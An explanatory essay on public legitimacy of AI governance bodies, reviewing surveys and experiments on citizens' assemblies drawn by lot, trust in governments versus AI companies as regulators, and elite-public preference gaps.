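People who support an advisory assembly of citizens drawn by lot may not want it to make decisions. Bedock and Pilet (2020) note in *Who Supports Citizens Selected by Lot to be the Main Policymakers?* that the few earlier studies of public support had asked only about advisory assemblies. They used the 2017 French Election Study to examine support for having citizens drawn by lot, rather than politicians, make the most important decisions. They treated this reform separately from referendums and greater participation because people could want one without the others.

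More recent French figures also suggest that approval differs from trust. *Courant* (2026), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, reports that 67% of respondents thought it good for citizens to take part in citizens' conventions, the French name for these assemblies, but only 50% trusted them. At least 17% therefore approved of citizens taking part without trusting the conventions. Even so, the share who trusted the conventions was more than twice the 21% who trusted the National Assembly.

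### When people dislike the decision

People tend to think a process was fair when they like the result, which makes real bodies hard to compare. Suppose one country's citizens' assembly writes AI rules that please 70% of the public, and another country's appointed panel writes rules that please 40%. In both countries, people who like the rules rate their acceptance at 8 out of 10 and everyone else rates it at 5. Average acceptance is 7.1 in the first country and 6.2 in the second, so the assembly appears more legitimate even though the selection method made no difference.

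Studies deal with this problem in several ways. The Northern Irish survey adjusted for people's preferences. The seven-country experiment didn't mention results, though some respondents may have guessed that experts would agree with them. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, then described to each of them an imaginary decision that went against their view. This is a demanding test because people on the winning side tend to accept a decision however it was made.

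Either parliament or a referendum made the final decision. In some versions a citizens' assembly gave advice beforehand. When the assembly opposed the respondent's view, the final decision followed its advice, and when it agreed with the respondent, the final decision went against it. These are the average ratings out of 10, worked out from the published estimates:

| | Fairness, parliament decides | Fairness, referendum decides | Acceptance, parliament decides | Acceptance, referendum decides |
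|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assembly | 4.7 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Assembly's advice followed | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Assembly's advice rejected | 5.0 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 7.0 |

When parliament decided, people who had lost in both the assembly and parliament rated the process as fairer than people who had lost only in parliament. Fairness ratings changed little when an assembly took people's side and parliament then overruled it. On average, an assembly raised the ratings by 0.27 standard deviations and a referendum raised them by 0.57, perhaps because a referendum gives everyone a say. These gains came mainly from people who distrusted politicians.

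Around two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of the country's best-known assembly, so the idea of an assembly may be less persuasive where nobody has seen one at work. The sample also underrepresented people with little education or little interest in politics.

Ignoring an assembly did no measurable harm in the Irish experiment, but it did in a Belgian one. Van Dijk and Lefevere surveyed 3,102 people in Belgium for *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* Compared with an ordinary decision by representatives, an assembly tended to raise political support when the government adopted all its recommendations and to lower it when the government adopted none. The two experiments measured different things, since the Irish one asked about a single decision rather than political support. Either way, a government that doesn't expect to follow an assembly's advice on AI has little to gain from asking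 for it.

### Who people want to govern AI

These experiments concern other subjects. Surveys about AI itself mostly ask which institutions should be in charge, not how those institutions should choose their members. The most detailed comparison comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals differed in three ways:

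- whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation
- whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them
- whether they would apply nationally or internationally

People preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, each by only about three points. The purpose of the rules apparently mattered much more to them than who wrote them.

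The small preferences also varied by country. Governments were more popular than firms in Britain, China, Germany and the United States, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference and Brazilians slightly favoured firms. International rules were more popular in every country except China, where people preferred national ones, and the United States, where neither option had a clear lead. "Government authorities" could mean a minister, an elected regulator or an independent agency, so the result does not show which selection method people prefer.

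Survey results can depend on the options offered, since a choice between only a government and a company cannot reveal a preference for combining them. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust to manage the most powerful AI systems. The options were a single company, their own government, another country's government, a partnership between government and business, a partnership between several countries, or no oversight. Respondents preferred the two kinds of partnership, although they also thought it very important for the United States to lead in AI.

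Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) shows that support for the government's role in AI safety depends on the question asked. The polling firm surveyed 1,690 American adults in June 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over a new model. Asked who should have the final say in disputes over AI safety, 49% chose the government and 15% chose AI companies. The government's share fell to 30% when the survey asked whom people trusted more to judge a model's safety, with 14% choosing Anthropic. Some people may think the government has the right to decide without thinking it is good at judging models, though naming a particular company could also have affected the answers.

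Verasight also tested the effect of wording by describing a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a publicly owned fund and telling a random part of the sample that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it.

Other survey questions let people support several things at once. In the same Verasight poll, 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful models, but the question did not ask them to weigh the reviews against any drawbacks. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports on a survey of 6,961 people in six countries. Respondents wanted governments to decide when AI is safe and developers to involve citizens in designing it. They agreed or disagreed with each statement separately, so they did not have to choose between governments and citizens.

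People's answers to polls are sometimes hard to reconcile. *Lost in Translation* (2025) describes a poll in which people preferred that AI companies regulate AI, yet only 21% said they trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. Perhaps some respondents took "who should regulate" to mean "who knows enough to regulate".

Trust in government to regulate AI also varies by country and over time. Combs's *AI anxiety* (2025) reports a Pew poll in 25 countries, which found that people tended to trust their own country most to regulate AI, and trusted the European Union more than the United States or China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds the most trust in Southeast Asia and less in Europe and North America. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that the two parties have switched positions,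 with Democrats now more skeptical than Republicans. This suggests that trust in the government as a regulator depends partly on who is in office, so a body appointed by one president could lose the confidence of that president's opponents before it made any decisions.

Support for international rules may not carry over to an actual international body either. In the 2017 experiment, people in seven EU countries liked a process less when EU institutions designed the policy or made the decision. A global AI body would have members, a budget and a headquarters, and people could object to any of these.

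### Governments and companies have to accept it too

A governance body also needs the cooperation of people who can obstruct it, and they do not always agree with the public. In Belgium, the political scientist Vincent Jacquet and colleagues found that members of parliament largely opposed giving people chosen by lot more than an advisory role in political office. Left-wing members tended to be more open to an assembly of both elected and randomly chosen people. Parliaments would normally have to give such a body its powers, so this opposition could matter more than a favourable poll.

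Governments can also accept an assembly and then disregard much of its work. Germann and colleagues cite the French climate convention, where the government rejected 53% of the recommendations and changed another 37%. For an international body, the support of a few governments can matter more than that of most of the world's public. The United States, for example, opposed the UN's scientific panel on AI, and survey results would not oblige it to cooperate.

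AI companies control the models and much of the information about them. A national regulator can use the law to demand access, but an advisory body usually has to ask, so it may be tempted to include members whom the companies find reassuring. That could damage its standing with the public. Only 9% of Verasight's respondents thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect people, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

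The people most likely to be appointed to an AI body may also have different preferences from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people with high incomes, high levels of education and managerial or professional jobs with everyone else. This group had a weaker preference for safety over innovation and a stronger preference for governments over firms. A board of such people might suit ministers but give less weight to safety than the public would like.

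### Acceptance and the right to decide

All these studies measure whether people *believe* that a body has the right to decide. Whether it has that right is a moral question, which people can get wrong. For example, an AI company could draw an ethics board by lot, advertise how closely it resembled the public, and keep control of its agenda and information. The experiments suggest that this would raise the board's ratings, but it would not give the company any more right to decide.

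Lafont's objection that the public cannot vote out people chosen by lot still holds, even if those people seem "like me". Defenders of assemblies can answer that people usually have good reasons to trust others who share their experiences. Such similarity is a reason to expect an assembly to consider your interests, but it doesn't guarantee that the assembly will do so.

A body may also score badly in a poll while doing what it should, such as protecting an unpopular minority from a biased policing system. Average ratings can hide the views of the people with most at stake. A representative sample of 1,000 will include only about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, so an AI regulator could poll well even if everyone in that group had good reason to reject it.
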